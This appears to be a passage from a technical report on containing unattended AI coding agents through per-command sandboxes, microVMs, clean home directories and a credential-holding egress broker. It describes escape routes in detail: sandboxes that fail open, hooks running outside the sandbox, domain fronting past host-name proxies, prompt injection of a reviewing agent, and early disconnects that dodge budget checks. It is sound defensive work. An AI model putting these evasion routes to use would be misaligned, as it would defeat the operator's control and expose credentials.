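The per-command sandbox confines only shell commands. The file tools, MCP servers and hooks already mentioned run outside it, as does Claude Code's computer-use feature, which opens applications on the user's actual desktop. Sandboxed commands also inherit the harness's environment variables by default, including any credentials in them, although the `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` setting removes Anthropic's and the cloud providers' credentials. Anthropic considers the per-command sandbox insufficient for fully unattended runs, even when a classifier reviews each action.

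For those runs, Anthropic recommends a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime. The runtime, which is in beta, applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap restrictions to any process. Starting Claude Code through it also confines the file tools, hooks and MCP servers. The user has to allow writes to the project, a folder for temporary files and Claude Code's configuration in the home directory, but should still forbid writes to the files in that directory that define hooks and MCP servers, in line with NVIDIA's rule on configuration files. A supervisor can also discard the home directory after each run.

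Whole-harness sandboxing is the right choice for a supervisor because the harness is untrusted. However, every process in the worker shares the harness's route to the broker, so a tampered test script can send its own model requests. A per-command sandbox would prevent this. Operators who want both protections have to run one sandbox inside another.

### What happens when a sandbox cannot start

A control fails open if it allows an action when the control itself is not working. According to Anthropic's documentation as of June 2026, Claude Code's per-command sandbox fails open by default. If a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. A developer at the keyboard may notice the warning, but an unattended worker would probably keep running for hours without anyone seeing it.

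An administrator can set `failIfUnavailable` so that Claude Code refuses to start if the sandbox is unavailable. By default, if a command fails because of the sandbox's restrictions, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, subject to the normal permission checks. Turning off `allowUnsandboxedCommands` forbids this. A third setting, `excludedCommands`, lists programs that always run outside the sandbox. Administrators can lock the first two settings, but a developer can always add to the excluded commands. A supervisor avoids this problem if it writes the worker's settings itself and doesn't rely on them for its main boundary.

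Anthropic's sandbox runtime behaves more safely. Without a settings file, it starts with network access blocked and writing limited to a few built-in paths. If the file is empty or invalid, the runtime does not start. Anthropic still warns that a clean start does not prove that the user's settings loaded.

### One sandbox inside another

If a harness starts its own sandbox inside the supervisor's, the outer sandbox may block system calls that the inner one needs. Whether this happens depends on which mechanisms the two sandboxes use.

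Inside an ordinary container, bubblewrap often cannot mount a fresh `/proc`. Claude Code's `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting reuses the container's existing `/proc` instead. Commands can then see details of the container's other processes, possibly including the harness and its environment variables. Anthropic says this setting considerably weakens security and should be used only when the container already provides the isolation the user needs.

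Landlock nests more easily. Each new set of rules can only tighten the earlier ones, and a process can accumulate up to 16 sets. But a process under Landlock's file restrictions cannot mount anything, and bubblewrap works by mounting folders. If the supervisor uses Landlock and the harness uses bubblewrap, the inner sandbox will not start. Claude Code might then run commands unsandboxed, but it would not run at all if `failIfUnavailable` were set.

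A virtual machine causes the fewest problems as the outer layer around a sandbox. The inner sandbox sends requests to the virtual machine's own kernel, which can permit them without affecting the host. Anthropic suggests this combination for users who want restrictions on commands as well as an outer boundary.

OpenAI's older documentation for Codex recommends relying on the container for isolation guarantees if Codex's sandbox does not work inside Docker. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a mode for this case, `external-sandbox`, that turns off Codex's own file restrictions. This is a reasonable choice for a supervisor whose outer boundary already treats the harness and its commands as equally untrusted. The operator should choose it explicitly, because a sandbox that fails silently also removes those restrictions, without anyone having decided that this was acceptable.

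### Eleven harnesses compared

Barbaste and colleagues recorded what each of their eleven harnesses uses to isolate its actions, in most cases as of July 2026.

| Harness | Isolation mechanism | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Docker, Apptainer (another container system), remote or cloud workspaces | Processes, files and network |
| Codex | Bubblewrap on Linux, with Landlock as a fallback; Seatbelt on macOS; restricted tokens on Windows | Processes, files and network |
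| Gemini CLI | Docker, bubblewrap, gVisor or LXC containers on Linux; Seatbelt on macOS; restricted tokens on Windows | Operating-system isolation with a policy for each approval mode; also removes credentials from environment variables |
| Claude Code | Optional sandbox using bubblewrap or Seatbelt | Files and network |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Docker, Singularity (another container system) or bubblewrap | Depends on the user's choice |
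| Hermes | Local execution, or a choice of Docker, SSH, Singularity, Modal and Daytona | Nothing locally; otherwise depends on the chosen system |
| Pi | None built in; optional extensions add a sandbox or a microVM | Nothing by default |
| Mistral Vibe | None | Nothing |
| OpenCode | None; permission rules only | Nothing |
| Aider | None | Nothing |
| OpenClaw | None | Nothing |

The wider sample did not support the initial suspicion that large projects were the ones that built sandboxes. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code but no operating-system isolation of its own. It refuses a long list of dangerous commands and scans files for hidden instructions. OpenCode is nearly as large and checks the syntax of each command before deciding whether to ask the user. These checks may catch mistakes, but when they assess a command, they examine only its text.

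Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing that a partial one inside the harness "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary." The fallback behaviour of Claude Code's sandbox lends this argument some support. The argument is a good reason to put the main boundary outside the harness, but it does little to justify running Pi without one.

### gVisor and microVMs

The kernel enforces every restriction in a shared-kernel sandbox, so one serious kernel flaw can defeat them all. gVisor and virtual machines reduce the worker's direct contact with the host's kernel.

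gVisor intercepts the worker's system calls and handles most of them in a separate program that imitates a kernel. Malicious code would have to find a flaw in that program first and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. Docker can use gVisor in place of its normal container runtime, so the operator can keep the same images and most of the same settings. Anthropic warns of a performance cost but says that it is often worth paying for untrusted content or for systems that serve several customers.

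A virtual machine uses processor features to run its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not directly expose the host. The hypervisor, which runs the virtual machine, and the code that imitates devices such as disks separate the worker from the host. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor, because a flaw in the hypervisor or the device code could also let a worker out.

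Firecracker reduces this risk by leaving out most of the imitated devices. According to Anthropic, it can start a virtual machine in less than 125 milliseconds with under 5 MiB of extra memory. Twenty workers would therefore add less than 100 MiB, not counting the memory used by each worker's own system and tools. On these figures, starting a fresh machine for every task is practical, and preparing its disk image and copying the project in and out probably takes longer than starting it.

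### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in its own microVM. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes five layers of protection: the hypervisor, the network, a private Docker engine, the workspace and a proxy on the host that adds credentials to requests. Docker lets the agent use `sudo` inside the microVM because it relies on the hypervisor to protect the host.

All outgoing TCP traffic passes through a proxy on the host that enforces the network policy. UDP is off by default, and the sandbox blocks ICMP, the protocol that `ping` uses. DNS queries go to an internal resolver that follows the same policy. Agents often need to build and run containers for their tests, and the private Docker engine lets them do so without access to the host's Docker socket.

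The operator chooses one of three modes for the workspace layer. With a direct mount, the agent edits the host's project folder, and Docker says that no boundary separates those edits from the host. The agent could leave a git hook or a build script that runs on the host later, and git hooks do not appear in the output of `git diff`. In clone mode, the agent works on a private copy and the user fetches the changes. This is the best default for a supervisor, because workers on the same project cannot overwrite each other's files. But the original folder remains readable inside the virtual machine, including untracked files such as `.env`, which often hold passwords. The third mode gives the agent no host folder.

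Several other connections cross the boundary even though the worker has its own kernel:

- The sandbox forwards the user's SSH agent by default, so any process inside can use the user's keys.
- Some MCP servers run on the host and not in the virtual machine.
- With a direct mount, a hard link (a second name for the same file) can expose a file that also has a name outside the workspace.
- Processes can write text to the host's clipboard, though they cannot read the text already there.

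A supervisor should turn off the SSH agent and the local MCP servers, even though users may find them convenient. In clone mode, the worker cannot write through a hard link in the main workspace because the host's copy is read-only.

### Whether a shared kernel is enough

Anthropic argues for a shared kernel mainly because it takes less effort. Its sandbox runtime needs no container images or network setup, and Anthropic says it "raises the bar significantly" for many individual developers and automated builds. The company acknowledges that a kernel flaw could allow an escape, but considers this acceptable for some threat models. Shared-kernel sandboxes are also easy to start in large numbers and work on servers where the operator cannot run virtual machines.

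A separate kernel does not protect against configuration mistakes. A forwarded SSH agent or an accidentally mounted folder gives a worker in a microVM the same access it would have in a container. The model connection is also open in both cases. An operator with only a few days may reduce the risk more by checking mounts and sockets than by moving to virtual machines.

The opposing argument is that a configuration mistake usually exposes one folder or service, while a successful attack on the kernel can expose the host, every other worker on it and possibly the broker with its vendor credentials. The sandbox itself can add to this risk, because user namespaces let ordinary processes reach more of the kernel's code. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel, and Anthropic advises one when the operator's security policy requires kernel-level separation.

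The choice depends mostly on whose code the worker runs. A shared-kernel sandbox on an up-to-date host is probably enough for a team that works on its own repositories with a fixed set of packages. A supervisor that runs several vendors' harnesses unattended and lets them install packages from the internet should use a microVM or gVisor where it can. A microVM adds start-up time and memory use, but these matter far less than losing every vendor credential. If only a shared kernel is available, the operator can limit the damage by running the broker on a different machine.

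### What documentation can establish

Official documentation describes what a vendor intends a sandbox to do and which settings control it. It is also good evidence of weaknesses the vendor admits, since a vendor has little reason to invent them. For example, Anthropic states that commands run unsandboxed when the sandbox cannot start, which is more useful to an operator than a general promise of isolation.

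Source code can show, for example, whether a harness actually requests a new network namespace. But Barbaste and colleagues compared how the harnesses are built and did not attack the sandboxes. Even if the code makes the right system call, the kernel on a particular host may not permit it, or another route may remain open.

Both kinds of evidence also go out of date quickly. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, November 2025) reported that Codex used Landlock and seccomp on Linux. A diagram by Vaughan from April 2026 shows the same pair, although OpenAI's developers had been building bubblewrap into the Linux version since February. By July, Landlock was only a fallback. If an operator designed an outer sandbox around the older description, Codex's inner sandbox might no longer start after an update.

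## Building a clean home directory for each worker

A supervisor that confines a worker must also select which files to put inside the sandbox. A harness needs a home directory, where it looks for its settings and login and stores its session records. The user's own home directory holds far more than that, so the supervisor builds a new one for each worker.

### What harnesses keep in the home directory

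Claude Code keeps most of its files in `~/.claude`, and Codex uses `~/.codex`. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation and *OpenAI Codex CLI* (2026), an inventory that the sandboxing project Agent Safehouse compiled from Codex's source code as of 12 February 2026.

| Kind of file | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Login | `.credentials.json` or the macOS Keychain; named profiles in `~/.config/anthropic` | `auth.json` or the operating system's keychain |
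| Settings | `settings.json`, `~/.claude.json` | `config.toml`, `.env` |
| Programs that run automatically | Hooks, plugins | Notification commands |
| MCP servers | Personal definitions in `~/.claude.json` | Definitions in `config.toml`; logins in `.credentials.json` or the keychain |
| Instructions and memory | `CLAUDE.md`, skills (reusable instructions), a memory folder for each project | Skills, custom prompts, memories in a database |
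| Session records | Transcripts, prompt history, snapshots of files | Session files, command history, logs |
| Working files | Shell snapshots, backups, background-job state | Links to helper programs |

Anthropic notes that Claude Code's transcripts can include the system prompt and the instruction files the harness loaded, as well as tool output. A debugging command, `/heapdump`, saves a copy of the program's memory, including the full conversation and any credentials the process held. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, but neither that clean-up nor the `claude purge` command deletes the memory copies.

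Codex loads `~/.codex/.env` at start-up and adds its variables to the environment, except those whose names begin with `CODEX_`. If a supervisor clears the environment but copies in the user's `~/.codex` folder, the worker still gets any secrets in that file.

Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity both use the folder `~/.gemini`. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) gives `~/.gemini/config/mcp_config.json` as the place where Antigravity looks for MCP servers. Gemini CLI may arrange the folder differently, so an operator shouldn't infer one program's layout from the other's. It is safer to start the harness in an empty home directory and use a system-call tracer such as `strace` to record the files it tries to open. This method works for any harness, and the operator should repeat it after updates.

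The rest of the home directory is usually worth more to a thief than the model login. It may contain SSH keys, cloud credentials in `~/.aws` or `~/.config/gcloud`, and Kubernetes cluster credentials in `~/.kube/config`. The files `~/.npmrc` and `~/.pypirc` can hold package registry tokens that a thief could use to publish altered packages under the user's name. Shell start-up files often contain keys too.

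Some relevant files are outside the home directory. Claude Code may create a scratchpad under `/tmp`, and Codex also reads system-wide settings from `/etc/codex`. On macOS, the login may be in the keychain, the system's encrypted password store. Each harness ties its entry to the path of its configuration directory, so a harness with a new directory will not find the old login, but the entry is still in the keychain. Programs normally read the keychain through a system service, so hiding its files may not be enough, and the operator also has to check that the worker cannot query the service. Running workers in a virtual machine avoids this problem.

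### Why changing HOME alone protects nothing

By convention, programs look for the user's files in the directory set by the `HOME` environment variable, but the kernel ignores `HOME` when deciding whether a process may open a file. Suppose a supervisor running under Alice's account sets `HOME` to `/srv/workers/17/home`. The harness finds its clean settings there, but a package script can still open `/home/alice/.aws/credentials` by its full path because it runs under Alice's account, which has permission to read the file.

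The same is true of `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` and `CODEX_HOME`, which move the harnesses' own folders. Anthropic recommends `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` for keeping work and personal logins apart, which is a matter of convenience. Even for that purpose, it does not separate two logins to Anthropic's developer console made without an API key, because Claude Code stores those outside the configuration directory.

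A harness still needs the variables to find its new home directory, but the sandbox provides the protection and must make the real home directory unreadable.

### Hiding the home directory or forbidding paths inside it

A supervisor can hide the whole home directory from the worker, or leave it visible and block access to particular paths. Aegis OS, a program for running several coding agents at once, hides the directory on Linux and blocks particular paths on macOS.

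On Linux, Aegis OS gives each command its own mount namespace. It mounts the entire file system read-only and covers every home directory with a tmpfs, an empty file system held in memory. It then mounts back the folders the command needs, such as those containing compilers and the agent's workspace. For Cargo, Rust's package manager, it restores the programs and downloaded packages but not `credentials.toml`. Everything else in the home directories stays hidden, including any key file the operator has forgotten about.

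The macOS version allows reads by default and blocks reads of paths that match a list of patterns, including `.ssh`, `.aws` and `.npmrc`. The list has to cover every place where a secret might be, including places that programs installed later will create.

Zhao tested both methods with ten credential files in different locations. A simplified copy of the harness vendors' sandboxes blocked only `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws` and `~/.gnupg`, so four files stayed readable: `.npmrc`, `.pypirc`, `.netrc` and `.git-credentials`. Aegis OS blocked all ten on both systems, and all ten became readable when Zhao switched off the part that hides credentials.

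These results support hiding, but the details raise two problems. Zhao's ten locations also include `~/.kube`, `~/.config/gcloud` and a folder called `custom_vault`. According to its description, the simplified sandbox blocked none of these three, so seven files should have been readable, not four. The `custom_vault` folder is also meant to represent a location that nobody anticipated, yet the macOS profile lists it by name. A secret in a folder with an unlisted name would be readable under that profile, so the perfect macOS score shows only that the listed patterns work.

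Zhao also reports that file-access tests in early Linux runs passed without testing anything, because a temporary folder mounted too late had hidden every workspace under `/tmp`. An operator should confirm that the worker can read its own files before counting a refused read as a success. A simple way to test isolation is to put a canary file, which contains nothing valuable, in the real home and check that the worker can't read it.

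Hiding only the home directories still leaves other agents' sockets visible, along with credentials elsewhere on the disk that any account can read, unless the operator lists their locations. Starting from an empty file system avoids this but takes longer to get right. Aegis OS applies these mounts only to the commands an agent sends it, so a supervisor has to apply them to the harness as well.

According to Zhao, the macOS profile uses a list of forbidden paths because developer tools live in many places, such as `/System`, `/Library` and `/opt/homebrew`. None of these is in a home directory, so a profile could probably forbid all of `/Users` and then permit the worker's own folders, much as Aegis OS already does for writing.

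### The construction in order

The steps below assume a Linux host and a worker that will run unattended.

1. Create an empty directory that only the worker's account can open. Codex requires its configuration directory to exist, and its release builds reject one inside the system's temporary folder. Under Anthropic's sandbox runtime, Claude Code's configuration paths must exist too, because Anthropic notes that the runtime grants write access only to existing paths.
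2. Set `HOME`, `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` and `CODEX_HOME` to the new directory or to folders inside it. Set `TMPDIR` to a separate temporary folder for this worker.
3. Clear the inherited environment and pass on only a short list of variables: those above, `PATH`, the language setting and whatever the task requires. A filter on names, like Codex's default one, is not enough.
4. Generate a minimal settings file with the broker's address and a placeholder credential, a worthless value for a harness that refuses to start without a key. Leave out the user's hooks, plugins, MCP servers and personal instructions. Mount the file read-only, but let the harness write its session records next to it.
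5. Mount compilers, language runtimes and other tools read-only. Give each worker its own package cache, or a read-only one, so that one worker cannot alter a package that another will install.
6. Supply a copy of the repository without its secrets.
7. Start the harness under an ordinary account. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code refuses to run as the administrator with its permission checks bypassed.
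8. When the harness exits, stop any processes it left behind and collect the results. Then revoke the worker token and delete the home, the workspace and the temporary folder.

In step 4, the harness has to pick the placeholder over any other credential it finds. According to Anthropic, Claude Code first checks for a variable that selects a cloud provider, such as `CLAUDE_CODE_USE_BEDROCK`, then for `ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN` and `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, and later for stored logins. A leftover cloud variable would make Claude Code ignore the placeholder, so the worker would probably fail at its first model request. Claude Code also asks the user to approve an API key in interactive sessions, but uses it without asking in non-interactive ones. If company settings require a particular kind of login, Claude Code refuses to start with a key from the environment. A supervisor that mounts the host's system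 folders may import that rule by accident.

Codex can read its key from `CODEX_API_KEY`, if that option is enabled, or from a generated `auth.json`. In either harness, the key can be the worker token.

Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose credentials, so the repository copy in step 6 needs care. A fresh git clone leaves out untracked files such as `.env`, but it includes the project's full history, so a password that somebody committed and later deleted is still there. Cloning only the latest commit avoids this, as long as that commit contains no credentials. The supervisor should also check the stored address of the original repository, since some users embed an access token in it.

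Git worktrees, which are extra working folders attached to one repository, suit this purpose less well. They share the original's stored history, so the worker would need access to it. Claude Code can also copy ignored files into the worktrees it creates if the project has a `.worktreeinclude` file, and Anthropic's example lists `.env` and `config/secrets.json`. This is convenient for a developer whose tests need those values, but the operator can instead give an untrusted worker a disposable test database with its own password.

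Deleting everything in step 8 is more reliable than using the harness's own cleanup command, because `claude purge` leaves behind shell snapshots, backups and the scratchpad. If the home and workspace are on a tmpfs, their files disappear when the container stops. The supervisor should also check for abandoned directories when it starts, in case it crashed before deleting them.

### GitHub's case for sharing more of the host

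A home directory this bare can break software. GitHub's *Security Architecture* explains that many coding agents expect full access to the host and fail in a simple container. GitHub's Agent Workflow Firewall, which confines agents in its automation service, therefore has a more permissive "chroot mode". A chroot makes one folder appear to a process as the top of the file system.

GitHub has published two descriptions of this arrangement:

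- The documentation describes some system folders mounted read-only under `/host`, with the host's home directory and `/tmp` mounted read-write. The firewall also passes on some of the host's environment variables.
- A blog post by GitHub from March 2026 describes the host's entire file system mounted read-only, with empty tmpfs layers over selected paths.

The blog post and the documentation both describe the agent starting in a chroot at `/host`, but they differ on whether it can write to the host's home directory. The documentation was still online after the blog post appeared but has no date, so it is unclear which description is current. The two may also describe different releases. An operator who uses the firewall should list the mounts from inside a running job.

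GitHub chose sharing because a workflow has usually installed its compilers and packages on the machine before the agent starts. Installing them again in a container would duplicate that work and require the firewall to allow more network destinations.

The risk also depends on the machine. In GitHub's service, the "host" is a virtual machine, and GitHub discards its hosted machines after each job, so the home directory does not hold years of personal files. An earlier step in the same workflow may still have left a cloud login in it. On a developer's laptop, mounting the home directory read-write would defeat the purpose of building a clean one. A supervisor can get most of the compatibility by starting every worker from a disk image with the tools already installed.

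### Returning the results

The worker leaves a changed copy of the repository, and the supervisor has to extract the changes without trusting the folder. Anthropic suggests an overlay file system, which records the worker's changes in a separate layer above an untouched original. The operator can inspect, apply or discard that layer. The supervisor can also produce a patch by comparing the changed copy with the original. It should run git from a clean clone with its own settings, because the returned `.git` folder may contain settings that make git run other programs.

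GitHub divides the work among separate jobs. The agent's job has read-only permissions and produces a patch and a list of requested actions. In a second job, which also lacks write permission, another AI agent checks both for leaked secrets and malicious code. The workflow's author can add conventional scanners to this job. If the checks pass, further jobs with narrow write permissions carry out the actions. Prompt injection could also mislead the reviewing agent, because it reads text that the first agent wrote. Fixed limits on the number and kind of actions are not vulnerable to prompt injection.

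When several workers edit the same project, their changes can also conflict. Aegis OS compares three versions of each file: the one the agent started with, the current one on the host and the one the agent produced. It keeps both sets of changes if they affect different lines and rejects the whole batch if they conflict. It can run a compiler check inside the sandbox before merging. In ten trials, this check caught every case in which one agent renamed a function that another agent's new code still called by its old name.

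Files that run automatically need more scrutiny than the rest of the patch. Aegis OS requires human approval for changes to git hooks, automated build settings and files such as `Makefile` and `package.json`, even if the operator has already granted permission to merge. Zhao tried to merge ten such files with that permission, and Aegis OS held all ten for approval. The simplified vendor sandbox, which protected only `.git`, `.envrc` and `.github`, let four through. An unattended supervisor can queue these changes until someone is available to review them.

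Zhao acknowledges that ordinary source files can also carry harmful code, which runs when somebody builds or tests the project on the host. The supervisor should therefore test returned changes in a sandbox too.

### Settings files the worker has written

Anthropic warns that if a sandboxed session adds hooks, permission rules or MCP servers to Claude Code's configuration, they take effect outside the sandbox the next time the user launches Claude Code. A separate home directory prevents this only if the supervisor never copies the worker's settings back to the user's home directory or reuses them for another worker.

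Project settings files, such as `.claude/settings.json`, `.mcp.json` and `.codex/config.toml`, are stored in the repository, so a clean home directory doesn't remove them. Codex makes `.codex` read-only for sandboxed commands, but the supervisor cannot rely on that if Codex itself is untrusted. It should remove changes to these files from the patch unless a person has approved them, and start later harnesses with the versions from the trusted branch. `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` need the same treatment because later sessions read them as instructions, even though they don't start programs.

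Discarding the home directory also discards the memory and session files that would let a later worker continue the job. The supervisor can pass a transcript to a new worker on the same task, since that worker is equally untrusted and already has access to the same code. It should not pass the transcript to a worker on another project, which could read any secrets in it and follow any instructions hidden there. An operator who keeps transcripts for auditing should store them where no worker can access them.

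## How a model-egress broker handles a request

The settings in a worker's clean home directory point the harness at the broker and supply a worker token in place of an API key. The harness then works as if it were connected directly to the vendor.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose worker 17 runs Claude Code and has just run the failing tests. The harness sends its next prompt to a local port, and the relay inside the sandbox copies it through a Unix socket to the broker. The table shows an example request before and after the broker handles it.

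| Part of the request | From worker 17 | To Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Address | `http://127.0.0.1:8080/v1/messages` | `https://api.anthropic.com/v1/messages` |
| `x-api-key` header | Worker token | Anthropic API key |
| Other login headers | Whatever the worker sent | None |
| Model name | The one in the harness's settings | The same, if worker 17 may use it |
| Prompt and list of tools | Source code, test output, tool descriptions | The same, if the tools pass the broker's checks |

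The broker first identifies the calling worker. If the supervisor has mounted a separate socket in each sandbox, the socket identifies the caller. If workers share a socket or reach the broker over a network, each must send a worker token, which the supervisor generates at random, links to that worker's limits and revokes when the worker exits. A broker that cannot tell its callers apart still hides the vendor credential, but one worker can use up the whole fleet's budget, and the operator cannot cut off that worker without stopping the others.

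Next, the broker selects the vendor. It can give each vendor its own port or path, so that the worker never supplies a host name. A broker that accepts host names has to compare the whole name with its list of allowed hosts, since a partial match could send the credential to a server the vendor doesn't control. This is another instance of the confused deputy problem, and the simplest way to prevent it is to use a fixed destination.

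The broker then removes every credential that the worker sent, to keep the worker from using an attacker's account. Overwriting one header may not be enough. Classmethod's *Intercepting Claude Code Communications with a Custom Gateway* lists two credential headers for Claude Code: `x-api-key` for an API key and `Authorization` for a subscription token. If the broker fills in `x-api-key` but forwards the worker's `Authorization` header, which credential takes effect depends on the vendor's server. Building the outgoing request from a short list of approved headers is safer, but the list needs maintenance because a harness update may add a header that the vendor requires.

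A vendor's API usually does more than answer prompts. The same key may also allow someone to read uploaded files or start large batch jobs, so the broker should accept only requests to the endpoints that the harness needs. It should also check the model name, since prices differ widely between models.

The broker also needs to check the list of tools in the request. Some tools run on the vendor's servers, where the sandbox's network rules do not apply, so they may give the worker a route to the internet. OpenAI, for example, says that connections to remote MCP servers come from its own service, not the customer's environment. The broker can refuse requests that name such tools or allow only a fixed set of them.

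### Reserving the budget before the answer arrives

The broker has to decide whether worker 17 can afford a request before it knows the length of the answer. It can do this by reserving the highest possible cost. The request may proceed if

spent + reserved + (input tokens × input price) + (maximum output tokens × output price) ≤ cap

In this example with invented figures, worker 17 has spent $19 of its $20 cap. Its next request has 100,000 input tokens at $4 per million, which cost 40 cents, and allows up to 16,000 output tokens at $20 per million, which could cost 32 cents. The broker reserves 72 cents and forwards the request. If the worker sends an identical request a moment later, the broker refuses it because the total would reach $20.44. The first answer is only 2,000 tokens long, so the request actually costs 44 cents and the broker releases the other 28.

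Without budget reservations, ten requests sent at once would all pass, because the recorded spending would still be 19 dollars when the broker checked each one. Together they could cost another 7.20 dollars. The overshoot is small here, but it grows with the number of parallel requests the broker permits.

The calculation requires an output limit, so the broker must add one if the harness has not set it. It must also estimate the input tokens from the text's length, with some margin, and include any fees for vendor-side tools. If a connection breaks before the vendor reports the actual usage, the broker should count the whole reservation as spent. Otherwise a worker could keep its recorded spending low by disconnecting early.

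### Sending the request and returning the answer

The broker looks up the vendor's address itself, through a resolver that the worker cannot influence, and checks that the server's certificate matches the vendor's name. If the worker did the lookup, it could leak data in the names it looked up, or give the broker an address that does not belong to the approved name. A proxy that also serves other destinations should refuse names that resolve to private addresses, such as those of the host or the office network. It should connect to the address it checked, since a second lookup might return a different one.

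The broker adds the vendor credential only at this point, reading it from a store the worker cannot access. As with the macOS keychain, the worker must also be unable to query the service behind that store. Varlock's *Sandboxing* describes a credential proxy for developers' machines whose macOS sandbox blocks both connections to the background service that decrypts secrets and access to that service's files.

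A server can answer with a redirect, which directs the client to repeat the request at another address. The broker should not follow redirects, because doing so could send the credential to a server the operator never approved. If the broker fails at any earlier step, for example because it cannot read its list of budgets, it should refuse the request.

The log entry should record the worker, the time, the model, the token counts and the outcome, but no authentication headers. Logged prompts would help an investigator reconstruct what a worker did, but they contain source code and any passwords the worker has printed, so an operator who keeps them needs a separate, well-protected store. The worker must not be able to change any of these records. Without a log, the operator would learn about a hijacked worker from the vendor's bill, which would not show which worker was responsible.

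Finally, the broker returns the reply without anything that could reveal the credential. Some services quote part of a rejected key in their error messages, and a badly written broker may include the outgoing request in its own. The broker can replace such errors with a short message and log the details. It should also remove cookies and any new login tokens from the reply.

### A base address or TLS termination

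The request above reached the broker through a configurable base address, a setting that specifies where a harness finds the vendor's API. In Claude Code, this is the variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`. According to Anthropic, a proxy at that address receives plain HTTP requests, which it can inspect and change before forwarding them to the real API. The connection between worker and broker has no encryption of its own, which is acceptable on a local socket but not across a shared network.

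The other method is TLS termination. TLS encrypts `https` connections, and a program accepts a server only if the server's certificate is signed by an authority the program trusts. The operator creates a new authority and adds its certificate to the worker's trusted list. When the harness connects to `api.anthropic.com`, the proxy answers with a certificate for that name signed by the new authority. The proxy then decrypts the request, applies the same checks and opens its own encrypted connection to the vendor.

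Nous Research, which develops the harness Hermes, uses this method for sandboxes that run in Docker. According to its *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*, the sandbox holds opaque tokens, and the proxy decrypts each request and replaces the token with the real credential. Anyone who stole the tokens could use them only behind that proxy, so they serve much the same purpose as worker tokens.

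| | Base address | TLS termination | Proxy that reads only host names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic it handles | Model requests only | Any web traffic that reaches it | Any web traffic that reaches it |
| Can add a credential | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can check endpoint, model and budget | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change inside the worker | One setting per harness | A trusted certificate and proxy settings | Proxy settings |
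| Typical failure | The harness has no such setting, or ignores it for some requests | A program rejects the added certificate | The real destination differs from the stated one |

TLS termination is harder to run. Language runtimes often have their own lists of trusted authorities, so a Python or Java program may reject a certificate that `curl` accepts in the same worker. Some programs accept only one particular certificate and will reject the proxy's. Anyone who has the private key of the proxy's certificate authority can impersonate any website to the workers that trust it, so the key has to stay outside the sandbox. Creating a new authority for each worker limits the damage if a key leaks.

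A supervisor should therefore use the base address for model requests wherever the harness supports it. The supervisor needs TLS termination only for harnesses that do not support it, and for other services that require a credential or closer inspection.

### What a host name cannot prove

Many sandboxes include an ordinary proxy, which relays `https` traffic without decrypting it. A program first asks the proxy to open a tunnel to a named host. The proxy checks the name against the allowlist, connects, and then passes encrypted data in both directions. It cannot add a credential, because the login header is encrypted and any alteration would break the connection.

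The proxy cannot confirm the destination either. It can read the name in the tunnel request and usually a second name at the start of the TLS exchange, but the worker supplies both. A large hosting company may serve thousands of websites from the same addresses. Its servers select the website using a third name inside the encrypted request, which may differ from the first two. The proxy's own DNS lookup therefore confirms only that it connected to an address used by the approved site.

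Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its sandbox runtime, whose proxy by default accepts the client-supplied name without checking it. Code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts outside the allowlist by supplying mismatched names, a technique known as domain fronting. Hosting companies can refuse such requests, so the risk depends on which sites the operator allows. For a stronger guarantee, Anthropic recommends a proxy that terminates TLS, because it can compare all three names.

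A proxy that reads only host names is still useful for public package downloads, because they need no credential and the operator mainly wants to keep the list of destinations short. For a model request, this kind of proxy leaves the credential inside the worker.

### Serving several harnesses

Vendors use different request formats. Anthropic's and OpenAI's main endpoints take the model's name in the request body, while Google's takes it in the URL, so a broker that checks only the body would miss it. Authentication headers and the fields that report token use also differ. The broker needs a small module for each format, and it should refuse requests in a format it does not recognise, because it could not check the model or the budget.

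Because the broker holds credentials, forwarding each vendor's format nearly unchanged is better than translating them all into one. Translation would let the harness treat every vendor the same way, which makes switching models easier. But the broker would then have to interpret tool calls and every new feature correctly, and the added complexity would make it harder to inspect.

Models normally send long answers in pieces as they produce them. The broker has to pass each piece on immediately, because waiting for the complete answer may cause the harness to time out. It also has to read the usage figures, which may arrive only at the end, and be able to stop an answer midway if the supervisor revokes the worker's token. Streaming makes it harder to check answers for secrets, because a secret may be split between two pieces.

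A harness with an account login holds a short-lived access token and a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. If the harness makes this exchange through the broker, the worker can read the new token in the response. The broker should therefore refresh the token itself. This also avoids conflicts when several workers share a login, because some services cancel a refresh token once it has been used.

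Harnesses also contact servers to send telemetry and error reports and to check for updates. Setting a base address for model requests does not redirect this traffic, so it fails in a worker without a network, which is usually the right outcome. The supervisor should turn off telemetry and updates in the settings where it can, install a pinned version of the harness, and confirm that the harness still works when these connections fail. Adding a vendor's telemetry server to the allowlist would let the worker send data there without the broker checking it.

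Not all programs use proxy settings. According to Anthropic, `curl`, `pip`, `npm` and `git` do, and `fetch` in Node.js does from version 24 if the operator sets `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY=1`. For other programs, the operator can use a tool such as `proxychains`, which intercepts a program's network calls, or firewall rules that redirect connections to a transparent proxy. With either method, the proxy must still terminate TLS if it has to add a credential.

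### GitHub's API proxy

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs Claude, Codex and GitHub's Copilot in automated jobs. Each job runs on a virtual machine with three trusted containers alongside the agent's container. The firewall container sets up the network and starts the agent. The API proxy holds the model credentials, and the MCP gateway starts the MCP servers and holds their logins. GitHub configures each agent to send its model requests to the API proxy, so the system uses a base-address design.

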